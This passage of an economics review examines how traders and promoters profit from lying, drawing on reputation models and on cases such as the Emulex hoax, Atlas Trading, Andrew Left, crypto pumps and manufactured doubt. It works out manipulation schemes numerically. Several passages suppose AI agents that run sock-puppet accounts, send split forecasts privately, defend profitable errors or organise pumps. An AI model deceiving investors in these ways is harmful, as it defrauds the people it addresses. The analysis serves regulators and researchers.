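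Lying also makes him likely to lose trust, which would rise to 0.90 after a right announcement but fall to 0.37 after a wrong one. Suppose one more round remains. With trust at 0.90, a final lie would earn him 54 cents. With trust at 0.37, investors would ignore him and he would make only the 30 cents that his private information is worth. He has an 80% chance of the higher trust if he tells the truth now and a 20% chance if he lies. Lying now therefore costs him an expected 0.6 × 24 cents, about 15 cents, in the final round. That is less than he gains from the lie now, so he lies. If he could trade twice as many shares in the final round, the cost would be 29 cents and he would do better to tell the truth first.

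In equilibrium, an opportunistic speaker sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. Investors who foresee this give less weight to a correct announcement. Morris finds a similar mix of truth and lies in his own model, where advisers lie most when their reputation is very high or very low, because one announcement then changes it little. A long record of accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, since the speaker may have been waiting for a larger trade.

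Concern for reputation can also keep honest speakers from sharing what they know. When every opportunist says "good", saying it lowers trust in the speaker even if it proves true. In the table, trust falls from 0.70 to 0.65 after a correct "good", while anyone who says "bad" must be honest. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next year therefore has a reason to say "bad" today, whatever her signal. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough to her, nobody conveys any information in the current round. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models analysts who may be experts or quacks and who choose when to make a forecast. In the model, any forecast hurts an analyst's reputation in the short run, and late forecasts hurt it more, while the reputation of an analyst who says nothing slowly improves.

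### Rumours and other sources of information

Listeners seldom know who started a rumour, so they cannot check that person's track record. They might still trade on it if it comes from someone like the informed investor in Van Bommel's model, who gives her followers vague but true tips. Suppose she knows that a share trading at $10.00 is worth $10.40. She buys what she can, then tells her followers that the share is underpriced, but not by how much. Their purchases might take the price to $10.20 or to $10.70. At $10.70 she sells her shares, sells more short, and profits again as the price falls. Her followers can afford to act on such tips because the tips are true.

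In this version of the model, however, she cannot lie. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, notes that when Van Bommel allows lying, an opportunist who spreads only one rumour has no reason to tell the truth. Followers can trust her only if the game is repeated and she has a reputation to protect.

A second source of information can make even a single announcement credible. *Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (Barbosa, 2008) models a manipulator who takes a position, makes an announcement, and closes the position once the price has reacted. Suppose his signal is good and investors, who have no other information, believe whatever he announces. He can buy at 50 cents, say "good" and sell at 80, or sell short at 50, say "bad" and buy back at 20. Both plans earn 30 cents, so he has no reason to prefer the truth and investors have no reason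 to believe him.

Now give the investors their own signal, also right 80% of the time. When his signal is good, theirs is good too with probability 0.68. If he truthfully says "good", the price goes to 94 cents when their signal agrees and stays at 50 when it doesn't, which averages 80 cents. If he says "bad", the price stays at 50 cents when their signal is good and falls to 6 cents when it is bad, which averages about 36. The truth now earns him 30 cents and the lie 14. (Barbosa's own model also includes investors who dislike risk and an uncertain supply of shares.)

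That advantage depends on him closing the position early. If he can wait for the asset to pay out, he can spread the lie, close his short position at 36 cents, and buy another share at the same price, expecting it to pay 80. His total gain is about 58 cents, nearly twice what he earns by telling the truth. Schmidt, in *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors*, builds a theory of anonymous rumours on this difference. A short-term investor wants a message that later news will support, while a long-term investor can profit from both the false price and its correction. Listeners can therefore believe an anonymous rumour if they think most of its possible sources are short-term investors. Schmidt also finds suggestive evidence in newspaper reports of takeover rumours.

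Many speakers can be credible when a single speaker would not be. Klumpp extends Benabou and Laroque's model to many informed traders, each with an independent signal. If the others report truthfully, the price will end up close to the asset's true value whatever any one trader says. A trader with a favourable signal therefore does best to buy early and report it, since his report can move the price only slightly in his favour. Listeners can believe the direction he reports, but not how sure he claims to be, because everyone who has bought would like to sound certain. The result depends on speakers having independent information and deciding separately what to say.

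### Restricting trades by insiders

If listeners cannot easily check whether a speaker was truthful, regulators can change what the speaker gains from misleading them. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed to protect the information in prices. An insider without a position makes no trading profit from lying or telling the truth, but he may still speak because his job requires it or because he wants a reputation for accuracy.

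Other models make the policy look less straightforward. In Barbosa's model, investors understand the manipulator's motives and discount his announcements correctly, so even an announcement that may be false makes prices more accurate than silence would. A rule therefore helps only if it makes him more truthful without silencing him. The manipulator prefers a market with well-informed investors and penalties for lying, because both make him more believable. But if regulators punish him for a poor forecasting record without proof that he lied, he may stop speaking even when he has something true to say.

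Barbosa applies this to a 2003 settlement with ten large American investment banks, whose analysts had recommended shares too favourably. The banks paid $875 million in penalties, separated their research from their investment banking, and put $432.5 million into independent research. Barbosa thinks the settlement was a step in the right direction that may have gone too far, citing two studies that found analysts' recommendations became less informative afterwards.

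Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* models the American rule that makes company directors and officers give up any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months. In the model, the rule removes the gain from misleading the market and then reversing the trade, but it can also block honest reversals that would have brought the price closer to the asset's value. Requiring insiders to publish each trade does not remove manipulation in the model, because a trader with no private information can buy, let others infer from the disclosure that he knows something, and then sell.

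A firm whose AI agent both publishes and trades could bar it from trading any share it has recently written about. The ban would remove this way to profit without anyone having to judge whether a post was a lie, but only if it also covered the owner's other accounts.

### New names, many accounts and private messages

Fear of losing a good reputation deters a speaker from lying only if listeners can connect his current claims with his past ones. Mitts extends Benabou and Laroque's model to authors who write under pseudonyms and can change them. An author whose trust has fallen to 0.02 starts again at 0.7 under a new name, and his next false claim raises the price by 26 cents instead of less than one cent. Even if his private information is perfectly accurate, so that a single false claim exposes him, he can keep lying under a new name. Mitts also reports that prices fell and then rebounded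 after pseudonymous attacks on American companies, as his account predicts, although he could not observe who was trading.

Mitts argues that investors can believe an author who hides their real name because honest authors also have reasons to hide theirs, such as an employer's rules or the threat of an expensive lawsuit from the company they criticise. He takes investors' trust in a new name as given. But if dishonest authors keep returning under new names while honest ones keep theirs, a growing share of newcomers will be dishonest, and investors who noticed would trust all newcomers less. At a starting trust of 0.2, the same false claim would raise the price by only about 5 cents, and so would a true claim from an honest beginner. This extension of Mitts's argument is conjecture, and it assumes that investors can estimate how many newcomers are dishonest.

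Running several names at once could be more profitable than replacing them one at a time. Suppose five accounts all say "good", and investors treat them as unrelated people, each honest with probability 0.7 and right 80% of the time when honest. The probability investors assign to the asset being good rises to about 0.97, compared with 0.66 after one announcement. If one opportunist who always says "good" runs all five accounts, their announcements carry no information and the asset is still worth 50 cents on average. Klumpp does not model false identities, but they would break his assumption that each message comes from a separate trader with little influence. Mitts found that human authors who switched names left detectable traces in their writing. Language-model agents can write in many styles, so they plausibly make running several names easier.

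In Benabou and Laroque's model, investors all hear the same announcement and judge the speaker on the same record. Private messages let an agent show different people different records, as in an old swindle. The agent writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise tomorrow and half that it will fall. It drops the people who received the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After five rounds, 32 people have seen five correct forecasts in a row from an agent that has no information about the share. Suppose one of them initially saw a 10% chance that the sender was an honest expert, right 80% of the time, and otherwise thought the sender was guessing. Five correct forecasts would raise that chance to 54%. This reasoning would be sound if everyone had received the same forecasts.

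An agent that can write to each person separately could also send each one the claim they are most likely to believe, or send good news only to people with money to invest. We can only guess how much this would add to its profit. Separate messages make it harder for readers to compare an agent's claims, but a platform that carries all the messages could detect that the same sender had predicted both a rise and a fall.

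## Pump-and-dump schemes and false rumours: the human record

Regulators and courts have reconstructed many human schemes trade by trade, documenting what people with a position in a stock and an audience did, what they earned, and what other investors lost. Some of these people lied about a company, while others lied only about what they planned to do with their own shares.

### The Emulex hoax

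In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student in California, bet that shares in the technology company Emulex would fall. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, described what he did in its complaint, SEC (2000). Jakob sold 3,000 shares short at an average of $80, but the price rose above $113, leaving him facing a loss of more than $97,000. On the evening of 24 August he pretended to act for Emulex and emailed a press release to Internet Wire, a distributor where he had recently worked. The release falsely said that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned, and that it would restate its profit as a loss.

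Internet Wire published the release the next morning. A news service ran a headline from it at 10:13, and in the next 16 minutes Emulex's share price fell from about $104 to $43. Nasdaq then halted trading in the stock. After Emulex exposed the hoax, trading resumed and the shares closed at $105.75.

Jakob closed his short position while the price was falling and made $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold after the weekend for a gain of $186,000. More than three quarters of his profit came from the recovery. He knew the release was false, so he knew the price would probably recover. Schmidt's long-term investor also profits first from the fall and then from the recovery.

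The man behind the Emulex hoax had sent the email from a computer at his college to his former employer. The SEC sued him six days after the hoax. A court ordered him to give up his gains of about $241,000 and the $97,000 loss he had avoided, which came to about $353,000 with interest (SEC, 2001). He also paid a penalty of $102,642 and was sentenced to 44 months in prison (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

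The hoax was therefore worth about $338,000 to Jakob, and being caught cost him about $456,000. On money alone, it was worth trying for anyone who expected more than about a one-in-four chance of escaping detection. Most of the deterrent was prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Accused in Emulex Hoax Is Released on Bail* gives the authorities' estimate that investors lost about $50 million, roughly 200 times Jakob's trading profit.

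### Borrowed reputations

Investors believed the Emulex release because they thought the company had written it. Social media made this kind of impersonation easier. In January 2013 James Craig, from Scotland, opened a Twitter account with the logo of Muddy Waters, a firm that publishes critical research on companies whose shares it has sold short. According to the SEC, he used it to claim that the authorities were investigating Audience, a maker of noise-suppression technology. The next day he made a similar claim about the drug company Sarepta, using a name like that of another research firm, Citron Research. Sarepta's shares fell 16% before recovering.

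Audience's shares fell 28%, from $12.35 to $8.87, according to the law blog SEC Actions. Craig bought $3,549 worth during the fall but missed the lowest price, and Courthouse News reports that he eventually made about $9. If he had bought at the bottom and sold at that day's close of $12.28, he would have made about $1,360. An owner who sold 1,000 shares at the bottom got $3,410 less than she would have at the close. Craig's profit depended on his savings and timing, unlike the size of the price fall, which came from the reputation he had borrowed. A court entered final judgment against him in 2019 (SEC, 2019).

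At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, three months after Craig's tweets, the hacked Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said that President Obama was injured. The main American share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, and the agency and the White House quickly denied the story (KQED, 2013). The fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the large companies in the S&P 500 index. All the major indexes still ended the day higher, Newsday reports, and some traders blamed automatic trading for the speed of the fall and rebound.

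Nobody has established that the hackers traded on it. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, claimed responsibility and, in a statement quoted by Modi, called the post "an expression of our outrage with US media". The case shows that a false report can move a market even when its author has no financial motive. A trader with a $10 million short position in the index could have made about $100,000 by closing it at the right moment. Most owners did not sell, so the $136.5 billion was not a loss of that size to anyone. Those who did sell in those minutes lost money to their buyers.

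### Promoters who lie about their own trades

Atlas Trading was a free forum on the chat platform Discord. By early 2021 it had more than 150,000 members, who followed the stock tips of a small group allowed to post there. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2022) alleges that seven promoters bought shares, urged their followers to buy and hold them, and then sold to those followers. It alleges that an eighth man helped by presenting the promoters on a podcast as expert traders. The complaint puts their earnings at about $100 million from January 2020 to December 2022.

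Shares in Camber Energy cost less than 50 cents in August 2021. On 15 September, when the price had reached $1.65, Stefan Hrvatin bought 100,000 shares. Two minutes later he tweeted that he was holding them overnight because "a huge day is coming". Within five minutes of the tweet he sold them all at $1.66, a gain of about $1,000.

Edward Constantin, who had more than half a million Twitter followers, made much more. He bought two million Camber shares at about 50 cents on 1 September, and over the next five weeks he told his followers to expect $3, then $5, then more than $10. He wrote that he would not sell below $3. On 5 October he repeated the $10 target, and about half an hour later he sold everything at an average of $2.61. The SEC puts his profit at $4.3 million. The fivefold rise may have had other causes, so the profit alone does not show how much his posts raised the price. Followers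 who bought and sold when he did would have made the same return. People who bought late took the losses, and the early winners could sincerely recommend him to others.

The complaint also accuses the group of inventing losses. John Rybarczyk told followers that he was stuck with falling shares in ABVC Biopharma and blamed short sellers, when according to the SEC he had just made about $68,690 by selling. A promoter who claims to have lost money alongside his followers makes a lie look like one of the honest mistakes in Benabou and Laroque's model, so followers trust his next tip more than they otherwise would.

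The same men face criminal charges. *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu* (Engelhardt, 2025), the appeal ruling, records an alleged profit of $114 million and reinstates an indictment that a lower court had dismissed. The podcast host pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. The others deny the charges, and the case still had no trial date in April 2026.

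One of them, Perry "PJ" Matlock, argues in *Case Status* that the indictment identifies no false statement about any company, only opinions and remarks about the speakers' own trades, and that a buyer who paid the market price got the share he paid for. Whatever its legal merit, the argument is weak as economics. Followers who think an expert is holding a share treat that as evidence that he expects it to rise. If they knew he was selling, many would not buy. An expert can therefore raise the price with a false statement about his own trades as well as with one about the company.

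A civil jury has accepted a similar theory against another promoter. According to Ryan (2025), in *Statement On Jury's Verdict In Trial Of Steven M. Gallagher*, Steven Gallagher, who tweeted as "Alexander Delarge", encouraged followers to buy shares he already held and sold them while still recommending them. Bloomberg's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025) reports that the jury found against him on all 31 stocks at issue. Konnath (2026), in *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*, reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to hold a second trial over the $2.5 million scheme.

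### Andrew Left and true statements with a false impression

Andrew Left founded Citron Research, one of the two firms Craig had imitated. On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of securities fraud on 13 of 17 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts his profits from the scheme at $21 million or more between 2018 and 2023.

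One trade in November 2018 shows the method. Left wrote to a fund manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked him to build a case for NVIDIA from the best ideas in recent analysts' notes. Later that morning he bought call options that expired in three days. A call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and its value multiplies if the share price rises quickly. He then tweeted that Citron was buying NVIDIA and expected the shares to reach $165 before $120, when they were trading at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, with the shares at $150 to $151, he sold the whole position he had built before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

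Andrew Left's arguments for NVIDIA may have been sound. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* notes that the government's case did not depend on his reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had attacked. Prosecutors objected that his trading differed from what he told the public about it. Left replied on social media that "there were no false statements", as quoted in The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*.

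The verdict may not stand. The jury filled in an outdated form and also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. Bloomberg's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked for a mistrial. On 25 August 2026, Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reported that the judge would sentence him on 31 August and that he intended to appeal.

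The prosecution has already changed how other short sellers write. Left had told readers that he might trade at any time, and prosecutors argued that he should have said that he would trade. Muddy Waters now warns that it intends to close most of its position, "possibly all", as soon as it publishes. This warning helps readers and is easy for the firm to give. But Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would frighten short sellers into silence. If he is right, some accurate criticism of the kind that Ljungqvist and Qian documented will disappear along with misleading criticism.

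### Which shares manipulators choose

Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, collected 142 cases from SEC litigation releases between 1990 and 2001. Nearly half involved shares traded outside the main exchanges, in markets with small companies and few daily trades. Only about 17% involved the big national exchanges, although the best-known cases involve large companies because newspapers cover those. More than four in five schemes aimed to raise the price, and hardly any aimed to lower it, probably because shares in small companies are hard to borrow and sell short.

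Prices in the sample rose during the manipulation and fell after it. Manipulators choose small, illiquid shares, which few people trade, partly because a modest amount of buying can move the price. If 5,000 followers each spend $500 on a share after a tip, their $2.5 million would hardly affect NVIDIA, but it could be several times the normal daily trading in a company like Camber. Small companies also attract fewer analysts, so fewer people can contradict a false claim. When a company has no profits and one untested drug, even an expert can't say with much confidence that a price of $5 is wrong.

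Aggarwal and Wu also found that trading was busier when manipulators sold than when they had bought. In their theory, this happens because some investors look for clues about value in other people's trades. These investors help prices reflect the facts sooner in an honest market, but when a manipulator is present, they buy when the manipulator wants to sell.

The AP and Emulex hoaxes succeeded against much bigger targets because the message seemed to come from a source that almost everyone trusted. Prices recovered within minutes after the AP hoax and the same day after the Emulex hoax, because the White House and Emulex could each refute the claim at once. A vague claim that a tiny company will soon be worth ten times as much contains nothing definite to refute, and the company's share price can stay too high for weeks.

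### Who buys, and what they lose

The victims of a pump and dump are usually hard to study, because researchers can see prices but not who bought. Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, solved this by matching the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a large German bank to 421 schemes between 2002 and 2015. Nearly 6% of active investors had bought into at least one scheme, and they lost close to 30% on average.

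Investors' past trading and portfolios predicted who took part in pump-and-dump schemes better than age, income or other personal details did. Some participants traded constantly and often bought similarly risky shares. Leuz and colleagues conclude that not all participants should count as victims of deception, since some seem to have sought out such gambles. This weakens any estimate of harm that attributes every buyer's loss to a lie. The finding does not reduce the harm to the many investors who bought one promoted share and believed what they read.

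Buyers respond even to senders they have no reason to trust. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) studied unsolicited emails that recommended cheap American shares. Someone who bought on the day the emailing peaked and sold two days after it stopped lost about 5.5% on average, before fees. A spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold at the peak could gain more than 4% on the most heavily promoted shares. The emails would have had no effect if every recipient reasoned like the investors in the credibility models, but a sender who reaches millions of people needs only a few hundred to believe him.

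### Paid articles and anonymous attacks

Unlike spammers, people who write for investment websites at least appear to have a reputation. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) examines articles on these sites that promoters had secretly paid for. Its evidence came from a later SEC investigation and from Rick Pearson, a writer who went undercover with a promotion firm and identified 171 such articles. The paid articles increased trading by small investors and raised prices.

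After the SEC made its investigation public, small investors traded less in response to all news on these websites, including legitimate news. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. As in Benabou and Laroque's model, opportunists harmed honest authors, who lost part of their audience. Small companies also lost readers who might have learned something true about them. Counting only the harm to buyers of the promoted shares would leave out these losses.

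The main evidence on false bad news comes from Mitts, who studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large American companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded. He estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack. Unusual options trading accompanied the attacks, which suggests that somebody had prepared to profit from the fall.

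That figure measures the change in the companies' market value, not anyone's profit. A rebound also does not prove that the author lied, because the price can rebound in the same way after investors overreact to a true but minor criticism. The options trading makes manipulation more plausible, although an honest short seller would buy the same options before publishing. Mitts's comparison of writing styles across accounts is stronger evidence of manipulation, because an honest author has less reason to drop a discredited name and start again under a new one.

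### Crypto pumps, where buyers know the price is false

In cryptocurrency markets, some organisers openly announce that they will inflate a coin's price. Xu and Livshits (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, examined 412 such events organised on the messaging app Telegram between June 2018 and February 2019. The organisers tell their members days ahead which exchange to use and when, but keep the name of the coin secret. At the appointed minute they reveal it, and members rush to buy. In one event that Xu and Livshits followed closely, the price more than tripled within about 20 seconds, then fell below its starting level less than four minutes after the event began.

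Li, Shin and Wang found a similar pattern across a large sample in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*. Prices rose by 25% on average in the first 70 seconds, then started to fall, and most of the effect was gone within an hour. Prices had often begun to rise before the announcement, which implies that insiders bought first. When the exchange Bittrex banned pumps in November 2017, the coins traded there became easier to trade and rose in price relative to others. The schemes had apparently been driving away ordinary buyers, who did not want to own coins that somebody might pump.

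Members of pump-and-dump groups know that the coin's price will soon be far above any sensible value, but they buy because they hope to sell to someone slower. The insiders bought before the announcement and sell during the rush, so their profit comes from the members, who also pay exchange fees. Beyond that, any gain by one member is a loss to another, so the average member must lose money even if everyone is equally quick.

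Dhawan and Putniņš (2023), in *A New Wolf in Town?*, studied 355 crypto pumps, which distorted prices by 65% on average. They attribute participation to overconfidence and a taste for gambling. Overconfident members are right about the coin but overestimate their own chances, while gamblers may have no false beliefs and be paying for the excitement. So an organiser can profit without misleading anyone about the coin, although many also encourage members' hopes by boasting about past gains and hiding how early they bought. An AI agent that learned to organise pumps would need an audience, secret information and a chance to buy first, and a test that checked only for false statements about the coin could miss the scheme.

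### AI-generated falsehoods

The clearest market effect of AI-generated content so far resembles that of the 2013 AP hack, on a smaller scale. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with an image generator, spread on Twitter. One of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. As with the AP hack, no one has established that the people behind it profited from trading.

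Fraudsters have also used AI to impersonate trusted people. In April 2024 the National Stock Exchange of India warned investors about videos in which a faked version of its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, recommended particular shares. Better forgeries are not the only concern, since Craig cut a company's value by more than a quarter with only a copied logo and a misspelt account name. The emails Frieder and Zittrain studied suggest that large numbers of cheap messages can be just as useful to a manipulator. In the cases involving AI, people chose the target and the lie, and AI produced the material. Those cases are evidence of how much money and effort deception takes, but not of whether an AI agent would decide to deceive.

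### The cases nobody sees

Almost every case above was detected. Jakob's hoax was sudden, enormous and easy to trace, and the SEC sued him within a week. Slower schemes can last far longer. InvestmentNews' *First Circuit ruling backs SEC’s billion‑dollar micro‑cap crackdown* (2026) describes how a group around the Canadian financier Frederick Sharp ran pump and dumps in tiny companies from 2010 to 2019, holding the shares through shell companies and in other people's names. Prosecutors also prefer cases with clear proof, such as Left's message about fast money, so a manipulator who puts nothing in writing is less likely to appear in a list such as Aggarwal and Wu's 142 cases.

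Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, tried to correct for this by estimating separately how likely traders are to manipulate a share's closing price and how likely the authorities are to catch them. They estimated that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated and that the authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. The estimate covers last-minute trades that push the day's final price, so it can't be applied directly to rumours. But if the authorities also catch only a small fraction of false rumours, the chance of detection q in the profit formula is much lower than Jakob's experience suggests.

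Court records probably exaggerate how often lying pays, because regulators have little reason to pursue a false rumour that nobody believed. Even the Atlas promoters sometimes did poorly. According to the SEC, three of them spent three days in August 2021 talking up Camber and made about $55,000 between them, and the group's first attempt with another company, Alzamend Neuro, failed. Court records also leave out people who had a position, an audience and a profitable lie available but told the truth or kept quiet. Without knowing how many such people there are, nobody can calculate how often the incentive leads human traders to deceive.

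## Profiting from an error by leaving it uncorrected

An agent can profit from sustaining someone else's error as well as from starting one. Suppose an agent bought 10,000 shares at $10, and a rumour it knows to be false has since raised the price to $11. If the rumour is corrected before the agent sells, the agent could lose its $10,000 gain.

Besides staying silent, the agent could practise selective disclosure, publishing true facts that support the higher price and omitting the one that would bring it down. It could also defend the error, for instance by claiming that an analyst who has debunked the rumour is paid by short sellers. Suppose the agent can't sell for a week, and there is a 30% chance that investors will believe the analyst by then and the price will return to $10, which would lose the agent $10,000. If the accusation cuts this chance to 10%, it is worth 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000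 to the agent, less its cost and the expected penalty.

An agent's silence about an error is weak evidence of its motives, because the agent may not have noticed the error. An attack on an accurate correction is much harder to explain unless the agent sincerely disagrees with the correction or gains from the error.

### Why informed traders ride a bubble

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, built a model in which traders who know that a price is too high do better to wait than to push it back down by selling. A share price rises at a fast rate g, at first because of real good news. At some unknown moment, growth in the fundamental value slows to the interest rate r, but overexcited traders keep the price rising at g. Better-informed traders notice the gap one after another, without knowing whether they are among the first or the last. None of them has enough money to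 burst the bubble alone. It bursts when a certain fraction of the informed traders have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size.

Let β be the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out, and h the rate at which a trader expects a crash, given that none has happened yet. By staying in she earns g − r more than she would at the bank, and she risks losing β. She stays as long as

h < (g − r) / β

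If the price is rising by 25% a year, the interest rate is 5% and 40% of the price is bubble, she holds as many shares as her finances allow until she estimates the crash rate at more than 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 a year, or about 4% a month. Then she sells them all and goes as short as she can.

How long she waits depends mostly on how long the others take to notice the bubble. In an example with the same growth rates, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance each year of the value falling behind, and two thirds of the informed traders must sell to burst the bubble. If it takes three years for all of them to notice it, then by the model's formulas each trader holds on for three months after noticing, and the crash takes 36% off the price. If it takes six years, each holds on for about 17 months, and the crash takes off 66%. In both cases the bubble lasts for a while after enough traders know about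 it to burst it.

A public event can end the bubble sooner, even if it contains no news about the company, because it gives everyone the same moment to sell. If too few traders sell, the price holds, and even those who had sold earlier buy back in because they have learned that the crash is not yet due. The small short sellers whom Ljungqvist and Qian studied created such a moment by publishing their research. By the same logic, someone with a large long position would gain by delaying or discrediting a report that everyone was about to read. The traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model can't do this, because they can only trade and each is too small to matter alone. The model therefore explains why informed traders keep quiet, but it does not address whether they would defend the error.

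### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The most highly priced technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange quadrupled in value between early 1998 and March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied how hedge funds, which are private investment funds with sophisticated managers, invested during those years. They found 53 suitable managers using the quarterly reports of shareholdings that large investors must file in the United States.

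These managers were riding the bubble. At the peak they had 31% of their share portfolios in the expensive technology stocks, which made up only 21% of the market. They had raised these holdings from 16% to 29% of their portfolios in the third quarter of 1999 alone. The filings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the funds' returns, which rose and fell with technology shares. If short positions had offset these holdings, the returns would not have moved that way.

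The managers' timing suggests that they did not just believe in the new technology like everyone else. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter, and the managers showed no such skill elsewhere in the market. Twelve quarters is a short period, though, so luck could account for some of this. The funds also owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, which is too little to conclude that they kept the bubble going.

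Managers who refused to join in struggled. Tiger Management got rid of nearly all its technology shares in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of its funds in the last three months of that year, and in March 2000, just as technology prices began to tumble, it announced that it was closing. Soros Fund Management instead raised its technology holdings from less than 20% of its portfolio to about 60% in a single quarter. It attracted new money until the crash brought heavy losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

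According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), institutions sold technology shares broadly in March 2000, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought them faster than before. The funds could profit at the expense of these buyers without telling them anything false.

### Hidden costs that no competitor reveals

A single trader can't correct the price in a bubble, but in some consumer markets any firm could correct its customers' mistake with one advertisement. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, use the example of a hotel to explain why no firm does.

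A hotel spends $100 to supply a room. Naive guests forget about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, then spend $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition forces it to advertise the room at $80, and it just breaks even. Now a rival charges $100 with free extras and warns the public about the first hotel's charges. Guests who hear the warning learn to avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Staying at the first hotel then costs them the equivalent of $90, still less than the rival's $100, so the rival pays for an honest campaign and gains no guests.

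Whether firms hide the charges depends on how many customers are naive. A hotel that hides a $20 charge collects it only from naive guests. A hotel that advertises a $10 charge can collect it from everybody, because avoiding it would take $10 worth of trouble. Hiding the charge is therefore more profitable when more than half of the guests are naive. If three quarters are, the room costs $85, naive guests pay a total of $105, and informed guests pay $85 and go to $10 worth of trouble. The naive guests subsidise the informed ones, who therefore have no reason to complain.

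Buyers who assume the worst of a seller who offers no proof can force sellers to disclose, but only if they notice that something is missing. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In another of their examples, a fund company that told its clients that picking shares doesn't work, and that fees matter most, would send them to cheap index funds, which earn the company very little. An AI agent that sells investments and is rewarded for fees would have the same incentive to leave clients' errors uncorrected, and could do so without misstating what it sells.

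Gabaix and Laibson expect particular hidden fees to fade as customers learn from experience, but they also expect new customers to arrive and firms to invent new fees.

### Manufactured doubt

Companies whose products do harm have sometimes gone further and worked to keep the public uncertain. In the best-known case, American cigarette makers responded to mounting evidence in the 1950s that smoking kills by hiring the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes the committee's main activity as finding, funding and promoting research that contradicted the growing consensus. The industry publicised some research by independent scientists, and it also paid for its own studies and published those that suited it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) draws on memos, released in later lawsuits,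 that show tobacco lawyers looking for sympathetic academics to fund. One line of research was on whether keeping pet birds, rather than smoking, raised the risk of lung disease.

Publicising only the convenient studies can mislead people even when every study is sound. Suppose smoking is harmful and 100 independent studies each have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. About 80 will find it and 20 will miss it. A politician who reads ten at random will see roughly eight that found harm and two that didn't. If the industry then sends her all 20 that missed it, she will have eight studies that found harm and 20 that didn't, though nobody has lied to her. A language-model agent could do the same by publicising only favourable news stories about a share it owns. If each story were true, a fact-checker would find no errors.

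The scientists don't need to be dishonest either. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but cautions that this doesn't make their work unethical or mean that the industry designed it. The industry may only need to persuade regulators that the question is still open.

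*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models this strategy formally. An industry can pay for reports that make its activity look harmless. Citizens don't realise that the reports are misleading and give them the same weight as scientific findings. The government is "benevolent but populist": it sets rules to maximise the welfare citizens think they have. The industry can therefore influence those rules by changing what citizens believe, without having to persuade the government's own experts.

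The industry's choice comes down to comparing the price of doubt with the cost of regulation. Suppose scientists put the chance of harm at 60%, and $2 million of reports would lower the public's estimate to 40%. If each percentage point of public concern costs the industry $300,000 through stricter rules, the reports save it $6 million. Once the science is nearly certain, the same $2 million might shift opinion by only two points and save $600,000, and then the industry does better to stop. (These figures are invented to show the trade-off.)

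A populist government is a poor defence against this because a reassured public feels better off even if the harm is unchanged. In the published version, *Manufacturing doubt* (2018), such a government may even support research so that firms can falsely reassure people. An independent research agency limits the damage.

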